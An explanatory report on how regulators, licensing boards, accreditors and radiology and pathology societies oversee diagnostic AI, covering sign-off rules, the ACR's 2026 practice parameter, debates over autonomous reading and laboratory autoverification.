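# How professional societies and licensing bodies have shaped the oversight of diagnostic AI

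## Who sets the rules for diagnostic AI

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses patient data, such as a scan or a tissue slide, and outputs a finding, a score or a diagnosis. In the United States, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most such products. By March 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,400 AI devices, 331 of them in 2025, according to MedTech Dive. Most are for radiology, the specialty that interprets medical images.

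No single body governs how hospitals use diagnostic AI. The FDA controls what companies may sell. State medical boards license and discipline doctors. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, sets conditions for its payments. Specialty societies, whose members are doctors in one field, publish guidance. Courts decide afterwards whether someone was negligent. Much of this system predates the software and was designed on the assumption that a doctor would make every diagnosis.

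### One chest scan

Real rules apply to the following invented case. A woman of 70 comes to a hospital emergency department at night with chest pain, and a technologist takes a CT scan. Triage software alerts the radiologist on duty, who works remotely from another state, to a possible clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologist opens the scan ahead of others in the queue, finds no clot, and signs a report saying so. Medicare is billed. Three days later the woman collapses, a second scan shows a clot, and her family sues.

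The FDA regulates the software behind the alert. Its regulations, published in the eCFR, define triage software (CADt) as software that notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent image is waiting. It does not mark a spot on the image or remove any case from the reading queue. According to the FDA's database entry for these products, they also give no information from the image analysis beyond the triage and the notification. So the radiologist knew that the software had flagged the scan, but not where the supposed clot was.

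The hospital first had to decide whether the product worked well enough on its own patients. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main society of American radiologists, has published voluntary guidance on that decision, a "practice parameter" for imaging AI. When it announced the parameter's adoption, the ACR (2026) listed the main steps: setting up a governance group, keeping an inventory of AI tools, testing a tool on local data before deployment, and monitoring it afterwards.

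A radiologist needs a licence to read a scan. CMS instructs its hospital inspectors, in *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), that a remote radiologist must meet the licensing rules of the state where the hospital, and therefore the patient, is. That state's medical board can discipline a radiologist who holds its licence, but it has no such power over the software. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association, makes the same distinction in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), saying that boards regulate the doctors who use tools and that the doctor is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The FSMB also expects a doctor who departs from an AI's recommendation to record why, and to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its output.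 Offering that interpretation is difficult for a radiologist who received only an alert, with no location or reason attached.

Sign-off is a licensed doctor's review and acceptance of a result before it counts as a diagnosis. For hospital imaging, it has a legal basis in the conditions a hospital must meet to take part in Medicare. FindLaw's *Condition of participation* reproduces the rule, which requires the radiologist or other practitioner who performs the service to sign reports of "his or her interpretations". The signer does not have to be a radiologist, because the hospital's medical staff decides which tests require one. But CMS tells its inspectors that the signer must be the person who "reads and evaluates" the findings. On that wording, a report that software produced and nobody read would have no eligible signer. The drafters were probably not thinking of autonomous software in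 2015, so they probably did not intend this barrier.

Payment depends on the report too. Under the eCFR's *Conditions for payment*, Medicare pays a doctor for interpreting a hospital scan only if there is a written report for the patient's record. Palmetto GBA, a contractor that processes Medicare claims, explains in *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020) that a "review" of an emergency X-ray or heart tracing does not qualify for separate payment without a complete written report like one a specialist would prepare. By the same reasoning, a doctor who only glanced at an AI result and agreed with it would not qualify for separate payment.

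In the lawsuit, a court decides whether the radiologist met the standard of care, the level of care a reasonable practitioner would have given. The family can also complain to the medical board, which awards no damages but can act against the radiologist's licence.

### What each kind of tool leaves to the doctor

Triage software changes only the order in which a doctor reads images and leaves the reading to the doctor. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks the parts of an image that may be abnormal. Under the FDA's definition in the eCFR, a CADe product is not meant to replace a qualified radiologist's review or to recommend a diagnosis. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterises a lesion, for instance by how suspicious for cancer it looks, but the clinician still makes the diagnosis and decides what to do next. A newer class covers software that both finds and characterises fractures,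 lesions and other signs of disease. The FDA describes the output of this software as informing the doctor's decision.

The FDA requires makers of detection and diagnosis aids to show that doctors perform better with the software than without it. Makers of triage software have to show that it triages effectively, for example by getting urgent scans read sooner. For detection and diagnosis aids, the FDA is therefore judging the doctor and the software together, and the software's performance on its own is only part of the evidence.

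Measurement software outlines an organ or calculates the size of a nodule, and a doctor interprets the result. The regulation for this software, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2050*, covers image processing "for the purposes of interpretation by a trained practitioner".

AI that drafts reports is harder to classify. Generative AI can write the text of a report, leaving the doctor to edit it. In a preview of its practice parameter, the ACR listed generative tools among the AI not currently subject to FDA device regulation and recommended additional local oversight for them. The version that went to the society's council in 2026 deals separately with foundation models, which are large models that serve many purposes. When the ACR wrote that version, no company was marketing a foundation model in the United States to give an overall reading of an image for patient care.

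Autonomous diagnostic AI is at the far end of the range, because its result goes out without a doctor reviewing that case. The standard example is IDx-DR, which healthcare providers use to "automatically detect" more than mild diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists it as indicated for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. In the eCFR, the FDA defines the device class as prescription software that evaluates eye images "for diagnostic screening". The definition has no clause reserving the interpretation for a clinician, while the radiology classes above all have one in some form.

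### How guidance acquires force

These bodies differ a good deal in what they can do to somebody who ignores them.

| Body | Its instrument | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Permission to market a device | The company cannot lawfully sell the product |
| State medical board | The doctor's licence | Discipline, up to loss of the licence |
| CMS | Conditions on Medicare participation and payment | Loss of Medicare money |
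| Court | Judgment | Damages |
| Accreditor | A finding that a facility meets set standards | Loss of accreditation, and of payment where the law links the two |
| Specialty society | Practice parameters and other guidance | No direct penalty |
| FSMB | Policy recommendations to state boards | No direct penalty; each board decides for itself |

The last two rows look weak, and the ACR emphasizes this in its own documents. Its AI parameter, like its others, opens with a notice that these documents are educational tools and "not inflexible rules or requirements of practice". The notice adds that nobody should use them to establish a legal standard of care, but the ACR does not control how others use its text.

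The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) requires hospital radiology to meet "professionally approved standards" for safety and staff qualifications. These include the guidelines of nationally recognised professional organisations, among which CMS names the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the American Medical Association. A hospital must be able to document which standards its policies are based on, and inspectors check whether staff follow those policies. The hospital has some choice over whose guidance to adopt, but once it adopts the ACR's advice, inspectors can hold it to that advice. It is less clear whether this applies to the ACR's AI parameter, since CMS wrote the passage with radiation and scanner safety in mind.

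Through accreditation, a professional society's standards can determine whether Medicare pays for a scan. Since January 2012, under a 2008 law, Medicare has paid for CT, MRI and nuclear medicine scans made outside hospitals only if the supplier is accredited. CMS (2010) chose three accreditors, including the ACR, but set no substantive standards of its own. In the final rule, as quoted on the ACR's accreditation site, CMS said it would rely on guidelines the accreditors already accepted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised this approach in *Medicare Imaging Accreditation* (2013). It compared the accreditors against nine standards that imaging organisations recommended, and found that two used all nine and the third used six. CMS had drafted national minimum standards in 2010 but had not published them. By January 2013 the ACR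 alone had accredited 6,855 suppliers, whose Medicare payments for these scans depended on meeting a private society's rules.

That requirement does not apply to hospital departments, and it covers how images are made, not how doctors interpret them, so it would not have applied to the chest scan. It matters here as a precedent. AHRA's *ARCH-AI Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging* describes ARCH-AI, a voluntary scheme the ACR already runs to recognise facilities that attest to good AI governance. In May 2026 the ACR's council also backed the development of a full accreditation programme for AI, according to AuntMinnie's conference report *SIIM*. Such a programme would be voluntary at first, but nearly all providers would have to join if Congress or a large insurer made payment depend on it.

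Courts have been more hesitant. The ACR cites two cases in a footnote to its disclaimer, and they treat guidelines differently. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Iowa refused to treat an ACR standard on fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray imaging, as a national rule on who may perform it, relying on the ACR's own statement of purpose. In *Stanley v. McCarver*, a 2003 Arizona appeal, a concurring opinion, which is weak authority, called specialty guidelines "useful in determining the duty owed". The two positions are compatible, because a guideline can be evidence of the standard of care without being the standard itself.

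A legislature could enact the guidance directly. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has drafted a bill for this purpose, the *Model Legislative Language AI Qualified End User Working Draft*. It defines the "qualified end-user" of imaging AI as a licensed physician who is trained to use the software and could interpret the images without it.

### Products and practice

Oversight of diagnostic AI in the United States follows an old legal division, in which the FDA regulates medical products and the states regulate the practice of medicine. Doctors worried about federal interference as early as the 1930s, when Congress was debating the law that gave the FDA its authority over devices. The U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), part of that law since 1997, explicitly prevents federal device law from limiting a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device on a patient "for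 any condition or disease", within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. The FDA keeps its powers over sale, distribution and labelling, and companies still may not promote unapproved uses.

In the chest case, the FDA could stop the manufacturer from advertising its triage software as a diagnostic tool, but it could not as easily stop a radiologist from treating the alert as a diagnosis. The ACR advises against that use unless the practice has made an informed decision to go beyond the product's intended purpose. Beyond that advice, preventing such use is up to hospitals, medical boards and courts.

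The division between federal product regulation and state licensing works well enough for a CT scanner, because the scanner's safety is a product matter and a licensed person interprets the image. Diagnostic software does not fit on either side, because federal law treats it as a product while state law generally treats diagnosis as part of practising medicine, which is an offence without a licence. A doctor's sign-off avoids this conflict. Once a doctor has reviewed and accepted the result, the diagnosis is the doctor's and the board knows whom to hold to account. Without sign-off, it is much less clear whom the board should discipline, and the FDA has limited authority over how anyone uses the product. The FSMB urges boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine, so that they can continue to oversee those who provide care, "human or otherwise".

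The breadth of general-purpose language models poses a separate difficulty. The FDA reviews a product for a stated use, and most of the tools it has cleared do one narrow thing, but a general-purpose model can help with diagnosis and treatment across many fields of medicine. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that such models strain the device framework and that licensing clinical AI, roughly as states license clinicians, would be more reliable. Their proposal would shift oversight of AI from product regulation towards the regulation of medical practice.

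Software also changes after it is sold, and the FDA has begun to adapt. In June 2026 it published rules, titled *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* in the eCFR, for a class of measurement tools whose makers plan later modifications in advance. The rules help when makers can foresee the changes, but they don't settle who is responsible for a diagnosis.

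### Where the parties disagree

Nearly all the radiology rules above leave the decision to a licensed doctor, and the most basic dispute is whether this catches errors. In the chest case, the doctor overruled an alert that may well have been right, and another doctor might accept a false one. If human review adds little accuracy, much of this oversight relies on a weak safeguard.

Liability is also disputed. The ACR and the FSMB both place it on the doctor who uses the tool, and the ACR places it on the practice as well. Neither the practice nor the doctor designed the software, though, and the doctor may not have chosen it. Another dispute is whether the FDA should check safety once for everybody before a tool is sold, or whether each hospital should check it, since its patients and scanners may differ from those in the manufacturer's tests.

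The societies that write the guidance on diagnostic AI represent the doctors who read scans. Requiring a doctor to read every scan certainly protects those doctors' fees, and it may also protect patients.

As AI acts more independently, lawmakers could keep requiring a clinician's signature on every case, drop the requirement for tasks where the software has proved reliable, or license the software itself. Each choice would give a different body the power to decide when an AI is good enough to work alone.

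## Why radiology societies want a doctor to confirm each result

At an FDA workshop on AI in medical imaging in February 2020, several researchers and developers discussed how the agency might authorise software that reads images without a doctor. The ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected in a joint letter to the FDA that June. Their chairs, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, wrote that such software "should not be implemented at this time", as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

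Fleishon and Haffty were discussing software that would identify normal examinations or rule out critical diseases. They argued that the public needed assurance that such software was as safe and effective as doctors before it could replace them. This included using other information about the patient and noticing secondary findings, which are abnormalities the scan was not ordered to look for. They thought this level of safety was "a long way off". They also pointed out that hospitals use many kinds of scanner and set them up differently, and that nobody had defined a way to ensure an algorithm kept performing well over time.

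They wanted the FDA to wait until the products already on the market were in wider use and had a record of safety under doctors' supervision, but they did not ask for a permanent ban. They also asked for tests on varied patients and equipment at several sites, and for labels stating which scanners and protocols a product was suitable for (Oakes, 2020, *Radiologists to FDA*). The chairs doubted that the FDA could ensure the safety of software that goes on learning while in use unless an expert doctor oversaw each use.

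Fleishon and Haffty did welcome one sort of autonomous AI. A patient scanned after an accident may also have emphysema, a fatty liver or osteoporosis. Radiologists often note these conditions in the report, but the findings never reach the patient's list of problems. The chairs suggested that software could measure them and send the results to the patient's care team through the electronic record. A radiologist would still read the scan, so the patient would be no worse off if the software missed something. But a false alarm could lead to needless tests, and differences between scanners affect this software too. The societies therefore objected mainly to software that replaces a doctor's reading, and were more relaxed about software that adds to it.

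### Scanners, context and time

Five societies made the case at greater length in January 2024, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They were the ACR, the RSNA and the radiologists' bodies of Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand. They explain that an algorithm's error rate in use can differ substantially from its error rate in testing if the scanners, scanning protocols or patients are different. An update can have a similar effect. One commercial breast-screening product recalled a substantially different share of women after an update, and its decision threshold needed resetting. An expert quoted in RSNA's *Radiology Informatics Experts Help Shape the Future of Artificial Intelligence* adds that state-of-the-art algorithms can fail after only minor changes in the image.

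This is a good argument for local testing, but it less directly supports having a doctor confirm every result, because a hospital that has shown the software works on its own scanners and patients has dealt with much of the problem.

The argument from context is that a radiologist can notice things the software was never built to look for. In the chest scan described earlier, the triage product looked only for a clot. A radiologist reading the same images also looks at the lungs and bones, and may know that the patient once had cancer. If the software correctly found no clot and sent the scan out unread, it could still miss a tumour. This is a serious objection to single-task products, which most cleared products are, but a weaker one to a foundation model that describes the whole image. In its 2026 practice parameter, the ACR raises different objections to those models, including unpredictable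 performance, limited clinical validation and unclear malpractice liability.

Changes over time are harder to deal with. Brady and colleagues tell users to expect even a "locked" algorithm, one that stays the same after sale, to get worse as equipment and patients change. They say that with almost all approved products, the radiologist typically spots a failure in a particular patient before the report is final. Hospitals can also check the software against radiologists' reports, which they couldn't do if nobody read the scans. Brady and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hospital that compares its reports with the output of a tool that detects bleeding in the brain, and finds that the tool has got worse on one CT machine since a software upgrade.

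A doctor doesn't necessarily have to read every scan. Brady and colleagues themselves suggest that hospitals could monitor autonomous AI by checking a random sample of its cases. A sample would show that the software was getting worse, but it would not help patients outside the sample whose results were wrong. Reading every case could help those patients if the doctor notices the error. The five societies accept that the doctor may miss it. They describe automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better, and say that tiredness may make it worse.

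### What the societies would ask of autonomous AI

The 2024 statement does not rule out autonomy. Brady and colleagues want regulators to separate advisory, semi-automated and automated systems, and to require more evidence and a longer record in real use as autonomy increases. They compare this to the automation levels for self-driving cars. But they suspect that imaging decisions will need human co-supervision "for some time", even when software only declares a scan normal or unchanged, since doctors act on those results too.

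To judge whether a system is suitable, they advise looking first at how it fails, because accuracy figures from the vendor or the regulator may not hold in a particular hospital. Elsewhere in the statement, they say a buyer of any AI tool should ask how often it will be wrong, whether anyone will notice, whether they will correct the error, and what happens to the patient if they don't. Removing the doctor doesn't change the software's error rate, but it makes it much less likely that someone will notice a mistake in time.

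The societies therefore want continuous monitoring, staff who can recognise failures, and a simple way to turn the system off before any autonomous system is used. Monitoring detects problems late, because a hospital needs a number of wrong results before it can tell that something has changed. To catch problems sooner, Brady and colleagues suggest checking whether each scan resembles the data the model was trained on, or running several AI models on the same scan and comparing their answers. They acknowledge that methods for continuous monitoring are not yet mature.

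These conditions are sensible, but the societies give no acceptable error rate or minimum length of track record, so a developer could not tell from the statement when a product had met them. The societies also leave open what to do where radiologists are scarce and the alternative to an autonomous reading may be a long wait or no reading at all. They call the ethical questions complex but do not settle them.

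### The 2026 practice parameter

The ACR's next major document was a practice parameter on managing the AI that practices already use. The ACR wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), and the ACR's council approved it in May 2026, with an effective date of 1 October 2026. It covers tools for detection, diagnosis, triage and measurement, as well as AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device. It excludes AI that works only inside a scanner, such as software that speeds up an MRI, and AI used only for business tasks such as scheduling.

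The most important term in the parameter is "qualified end-user", which also appears in the ACR's draft bill. It means a licensed practitioner ("physician" in the bill) who is trained in the model and could read the images without it. The parameter also requires training in how to judge whether the model's output is valid. Under this definition, a family doctor in a town with no radiologist should not rely on software to read scans that she could not read herself, however well the software reads them. This is a real drawback, because such towns may be where the software would help most.

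A practice also needs a governance group to oversee each model from selection to retirement. At least one member should be a qualified end-user, and the rest should come from other fields, such as IT, medical physics, administration and law. The ACR expects members to be impartial. A "clinical champion", the clinician who wants a new product, brings the request to the group but should not belong to it. Developers are not expected to join discussions about deploying their own models.

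The practice should keep an up-to-date inventory of every model in use. Each entry records the version, deployment date, intended purpose, manufacturer's instructions and local test results. It also records which patients the model is for, so that a tool meant for adults does not process children's scans unnoticed.

In local acceptance testing, the practice's own experts try the model on local data. They should agree beforehand on measures of acceptable performance, adapted to their patients. They can test the model on a system separate from patient care, or release it to a few users first. When the ACR launched an earlier AI programme, Christoph Wald, a senior official at the college, said that even an FDA-cleared product "must be tested locally", according to Applied Radiology's *ACR Launches First Medical Practice AI QA Program*.

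The ACR doesn't specify how many cases to test or what score is good enough. Brady and colleagues give more practical advice. They recommend comparing local results with the figures in the regulator's documents, working out how much disease the radiologist and the AI could find together, and sorting the AI's false alarms into types so that radiologists know what to expect. They put most weight on predictive values, the share of the AI's positive or negative results that are correct. These depend heavily on how common the disease is. If a tool is right for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, half of its alarms are genuine when one patient in ten has the disease, but only one in twelve is genuine when one patient in a hundred has it. A hospital can sometimes raise the share of genuine alarms by using a tool only where the disease is more common, for example by running a collapsed-lung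 detector only on inpatients.

The ACR recommends that training include documented procedures suited to the task's complexity, easy access to the manufacturer's instructions, and further sessions once users have learned what goes wrong. For monitoring, it recommends regular performance reports and a periodic review of any harm that may be related to AI. Practices may also track how often doctors override the software. Frequent overrides could mean that the model is poor or that a doctor needs more training, while a rate near zero might mean that doctors have stopped checking. The ACR's Assess-AI registry helps with monitoring by comparing AI results with radiologists' reports across many sites. When it announced the parameter, the ACR also told facilities to define "stop rules" that set in advance when to stop using a tool.

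Models that the FDA does not regulate need extra oversight because no outside body has checked them. They include software that a hospital built for itself, as well as generative AI. The ACR suggests they may need review by the board that oversees research on human subjects, more resources for monitoring, or further review by the practice's lawyers.

All of this is advice, and the ACR has tried to keep it that way. The preamble states that the parameter is not a legal standard of care and cautions against using it in litigation over a practitioner's clinical decisions. It says that a different approach does not by itself make the care substandard, although a practitioner who departs substantially from the guidance "may consider documenting" the reasons. In the Iowa fluoroscopy case cited in the footnote, this disclaimer counted against two doctors' organisations that were opposing the state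 nursing board. A radiologist sued over AI could use the disclaimer in the same way. But the Arizona opinion, also cited in the footnote, would help a patient's lawyer who wanted to offer the parameter as evidence, and a practice that had never tested its software might struggle to explain why.

### AI output that no doctor has adopted

The parameter has no section on autonomous reading but comes close to prohibiting it. The ACR does not recommend communicating AI output or storing it permanently unless a qualified end-user has incorporated it into the normal reporting workflow.

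Suppose software marks a possible nodule and the radiologist decides it is a blood vessel. If the marked image has already gone into the hospital's picture archive, the surgeon who ordered the scan may find it beside a report that mentions no nodule, and have to guess which is right. Brady and colleagues warned that referring doctors may not know how accurate a model is. They also cite evidence that sending results to the archive increases automation bias among radiologists. Under the ACR's advice, the radiologist resolves the disagreement before anyone else sees it. The ACR also asks practices to consider whether the report should mention the AI's output and say whether the radiologist agreed, which the law may require in some states.

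Hospitals need a model's past output to monitor it, so the advice on storage presumably applies to the patient's record and not to every copy of the data.

This amounts to recommending sign-off for any result that reaches the patient's record. It is also stricter than the 2020 letter, in which Fleishon and Haffty wanted software to send findings such as osteoporosis straight to the care team. In a practice that follows the parameter, a qualified end-user would first put those findings through the reporting process. However, the wording is not entirely consistent, because in the same section the ACR asks practices to "consider" whether output should go directly into the record or wait for review, as if both were acceptable.

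### From recognition to accreditation

The ACR had started a light check of how facilities manage AI before the parameter existed. In June 2024 the ACR (2024) launched ARCH-AI, the recognition scheme in which facilities attest that they meet its criteria. The ACR's *Collaborate on Quality, Safety and Informatics* lists these criteria, which resemble the later parameter and also include contributing data to Assess-AI. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined. According to the ACR, the first sites outside the United States achieved recognition in 2026.

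Attestation relies on facilities to describe themselves honestly. The ACR always meant accreditation to follow, but it cannot accredit facilities in a new field until it has a practice parameter for that field and enough qualified peer reviewers, as Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* explains. It planned to start accreditation in about 2027 and then retire ARCH-AI. In March 2025 the ACR expected its council to approve the programme in spring 2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program*. It announced the launch of ACR AI Accreditation earlier than that, on 1 December 2026.

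No facility has been through the process yet. The ACR expects to start the programme at ten pilot sites in early 2027, as Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. The programme will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Facilities will also have to keep an inventory of their AI. The programme covers some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device, so it may be the only outside check on those tools.

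Reviewers will judge how a facility manages AI, not whether each product is accurate. A well-run facility could earn accreditation while using a mediocre product, although its own testing and monitoring should reveal the problem.

The programme has little force so far. A facility that doesn't apply loses no Medicare money, because the 2008 law that tied payment to accreditation applies to the production of scans such as CT and MRI. In a text supplied to The ICE Community, the ACR promotes that older accreditation partly as a way for facilities to "protect your reimbursements". It can't yet make that claim for AI accreditation, which Tessa Cook, who chairs the ACR's informatics commission, described as an independent way for facilities to demonstrate their commitment to good oversight. Accreditation could still matter to insurers, or to hospitals choosing a radiology practice.

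### Colleges outside the United States

Radiologists' bodies in other countries also want a human involved, but they differ on whether better evidence could change that. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) takes the firmest position. It advocated a "human in the loop" in its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024), and a month later RANZCR (2024) wrote that professionals must remain involved in decisions "no matter how advanced the AI". Read literally, that means no amount of evidence would be enough. This is hard to reconcile with the five-society statement RANZCR had joined earlier that year, which sets out conditions for autonomy. John Slavotinek, RANZCR's president and one of the statement's authors, was more practical in AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. He said that AI could free specialists' time and clear backlogs, but that doctors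 had a responsibility to keep it safe through "continuous oversight".

The European Society of Radiology (ESR) has concentrated on how to apply European law. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) sets out its recommendations on the EU's AI Act, and the ESR names human oversight and users' understanding of AI among the main themes. In December 2025 the society added proposals on checking products after sale, in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025). An autonomous chest X-ray tool from the company Oxipit is already cleared for use in the EU, according to Medical Brief, which described autonomous radiology AI in the United States as still experimental.

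Britain's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) has taken the clearest recent position on autonomous reading. In *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (January 2026), it called autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" in the UK. It added that such AI could in time play a greater role in diagnosis, and that large British trials were exploring this. Like the five societies, the RCR would require stronger evidence for more autonomous tasks. It also asked for a single national system to monitor AI after deployment, and for a national discussion of liability, including for software that works alone.

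In the RCR's 2024 census, 69% of British radiology departments were using AI, but 56% reported no effect on workload and 37% reported more work. One would expect AI to save little work while doctors still read every image, though the RCR also points to the time it takes to introduce and monitor the tools.

In September 2026 a national commission published proposals for regulating healthcare AI in the UK, including continuous monitoring of devices in real use. The RCR (2026) welcomed the proposals. The commission had found that the public broadly supports AI in healthcare, but only with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when AI is used.

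Normal chest X-rays are a likely place for the UK to try AI reporting without a doctor's confirmation, because they are common and many centres have reporting delays. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* finds clear benefits in this approach. But developers and doctors would first have to agree on what "normal" means, and the UK has no framework for deciding who is accountable when the software wrongly calls an X-ray normal.

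## How pathology divides responsibility between laboratory and pathologist

Radiologists are only now starting to accredit the use of AI, whereas pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, cells and body fluids, have worked under compulsory laboratory oversight for decades. Their laboratories let computers release large numbers of blood results that no person has looked at. But AI has not changed the requirement that a pathologist sign every tissue diagnosis.

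### The laboratory director

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) are the main federal law on laboratories that test human specimens. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces them. CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025) explains that a laboratory has to meet the same requirements for Medicare approval as for its CLIA certificate.

Under CLIA, the laboratory director is responsible for the whole laboratory. Directors are usually doctors, often pathologists, though some are scientists with doctorates. eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* requires them to ensure that test methods are good enough for patient care, that staff are competent, and that the laboratory reports results only while its systems are working properly. They can delegate these tasks but remain responsible for them. One person may direct up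 to five laboratories and need only visit each of them twice a year, so the job doesn't involve checking every result.

The director must also state in writing whether a supervisor or the director has to review results before the laboratory reports them, so the director can decide that routine blood tests don't need this review.

In return, eCFR's *Analytic Systems* requires the laboratory to show that its tests work. The director must sign each procedure, and each change to it, before staff use it. If the laboratory uses an FDA-cleared test unmodified, it must show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and precision, and that the "normal" range suits its own patients. If it modifies the test or builds its own, it must establish the test's performance itself.

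After that, staff must normally check a test that gives a number by running two control samples of different concentrations on each day of testing. If a control fails, they have to re-examine every patient result since the last acceptable run.

### Inspection by other laboratories

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is both a specialty society and an accreditor. CMS approves private accreditors whose rules, taken as a whole, are at least as strict as CLIA, and treats the laboratories they accredit as meeting the federal requirements. CAP accreditation is voluntary because a laboratory can choose a different accreditor or a government inspection, but every laboratory must have some form of oversight.

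The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits more than 8,000 laboratories worldwide. A team from another laboratory inspects each one every two years, and the laboratory inspects itself in the year between, according to CAP's *Guide to CAP Accreditation* (2025). The laboratory has 30 days to respond to any deficiencies. Inspectors use checklists tailored to the tests the laboratory performs. There are 21 checklists, and in 2017 they contained about 3,000 requirements, according to *CAP Releases 2017 Laboratory Accreditation Checklists* (CAP, 2017).

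The requirements are specific. For example, a laboratory that measures the same substance on two instruments must compare them at least twice a year, and inspectors ask to see the records. Some laboratories fail because they never decided how close the two results had to be, as the College of American Pathologists' *2025 CAP Top 10 Most Common Checklist Deficiencies* (2026) notes.

This gives pathologists more power to enforce standards than radiologists have through the ACR's voluntary guidance. A laboratory that refuses to correct a deficiency cited by CAP could lose its accreditation and the basis for its CLIA certificate. It would then have to satisfy another accreditor or the government, or stop testing. CAP can therefore make its advice binding on thousands of laboratories by adding it to a checklist.

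*2025 checklist* (Newitt, 2026) explains that the College of American Pathologists (CAP) labels a new item on anticipating risks "phase zero", meaning that CAP collects data on the item but doesn't yet require compliance. CAP's inspections may also be gentler than government ones, because the inspectors are colleagues from other laboratories and CAP describes the inspections as educational rather than punitive.

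### Blood results that nobody reads

Most large laboratories could not function if a specialist had to approve every blood result. They instead use autoverification, which *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* defines as the automatic release of results under rules that the laboratory's medical staff have established, documented and tested.

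Suppose an analyser measures the potassium in a patient's blood. The software checks that the analyser raised no warning, that the day's controls were acceptable, that the result is within set limits, and that it has not changed too much since the patient's last test (a "delta check"). If the result passes every rule, it goes straight into the patient's record; otherwise, the software holds it for a person to review.

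One autoverification system, described in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, has 25,487 rules and automatically generates about 80,000 reports a day. In a laboratory that autoverified blood-clotting tests, about 79% of 83,699 samples passed and staff had to review only the rest, according to *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*.

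CAP requires laboratories to verify that an autoverification system works before they use it. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* add that laboratories should test every rule and make sure that no patient results are accidentally released during testing. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022) ran 720 test cases through their algorithm and then evaluated it on nearly 3.2 million real results.

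The profession responded to autoverification by writing standards for it, including a Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute guideline that laboratories in several countries have used. It had good reasons to welcome the technology. As *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* points out, manual checking is subjective and depends heavily on experience, and many laboratories are short of specialists.

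The rules only check whether a number is plausible and don't diagnose anything. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's name on a tube and the result looks normal, the software will release it. A human checker who saw only the number would probably do the same.

### Cervical smears

Cervical screening went further, because the machine assessed the cells themselves. In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a laboratory examines cells from the cervix for changes that could lead to cancer. Cytotechnologists, who are trained specialists but not doctors, do most of the first reading.

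CLIA already allows laboratories to report a normal smear without a pathologist seeing the slide. A qualified supervisor, normally a pathologist, must confirm every abnormal smear. An experienced reviewer rechecks at least 10% of normal smears, including some from women at higher risk, before the laboratory reports them. If a woman is later found to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must recheck her normal smears from the previous five years. Nobody may screen more than 100 slides a day by hand, and laboratories must not treat that limit as a target.

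The FDA approved AutoPap, an automated screener since renamed FocalPoint, in September 1995, according to BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Cervical Cancer Screening Technologies With Pap and HPV*. The device had to go through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Laboratories first used it to recheck slides that people had already read. In 1998 the FDA also let it screen slides first and clear up to a quarter of them without human review.

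Later devices instead select parts of a slide, called fields of view, for a cytotechnologist to examine. If any of them looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist reads the whole slide. Faison (2012) explained to a federal advisory committee how trials compared this method with full manual screening. Cytotechnologists in the computer-aided arm could not look outside the selected fields, even briefly, unless they had found something abnormal in them. Otherwise they might have caught cancers that the device had missed, and the trial would have overestimated the device's accuracy. The same problem could affect any trial of AI in which the doctor is free to look at everything.

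The profession then argued about how fast people should screen slides. CAP TODAY's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the FDA set a maximum of 200 slides a day for the first of these devices, approved in 2003, and 170 for another that followed in 2008. Both limits were well above CLIA's 100, which still applies to slides that someone has to read in full. Roberson (2012), commenting for a society of cytotechnologists, pointed out that the 100-slide rule was older than automated screening. The society wanted flexibility for new technology, but also more accurate records of the hours people spent screening.

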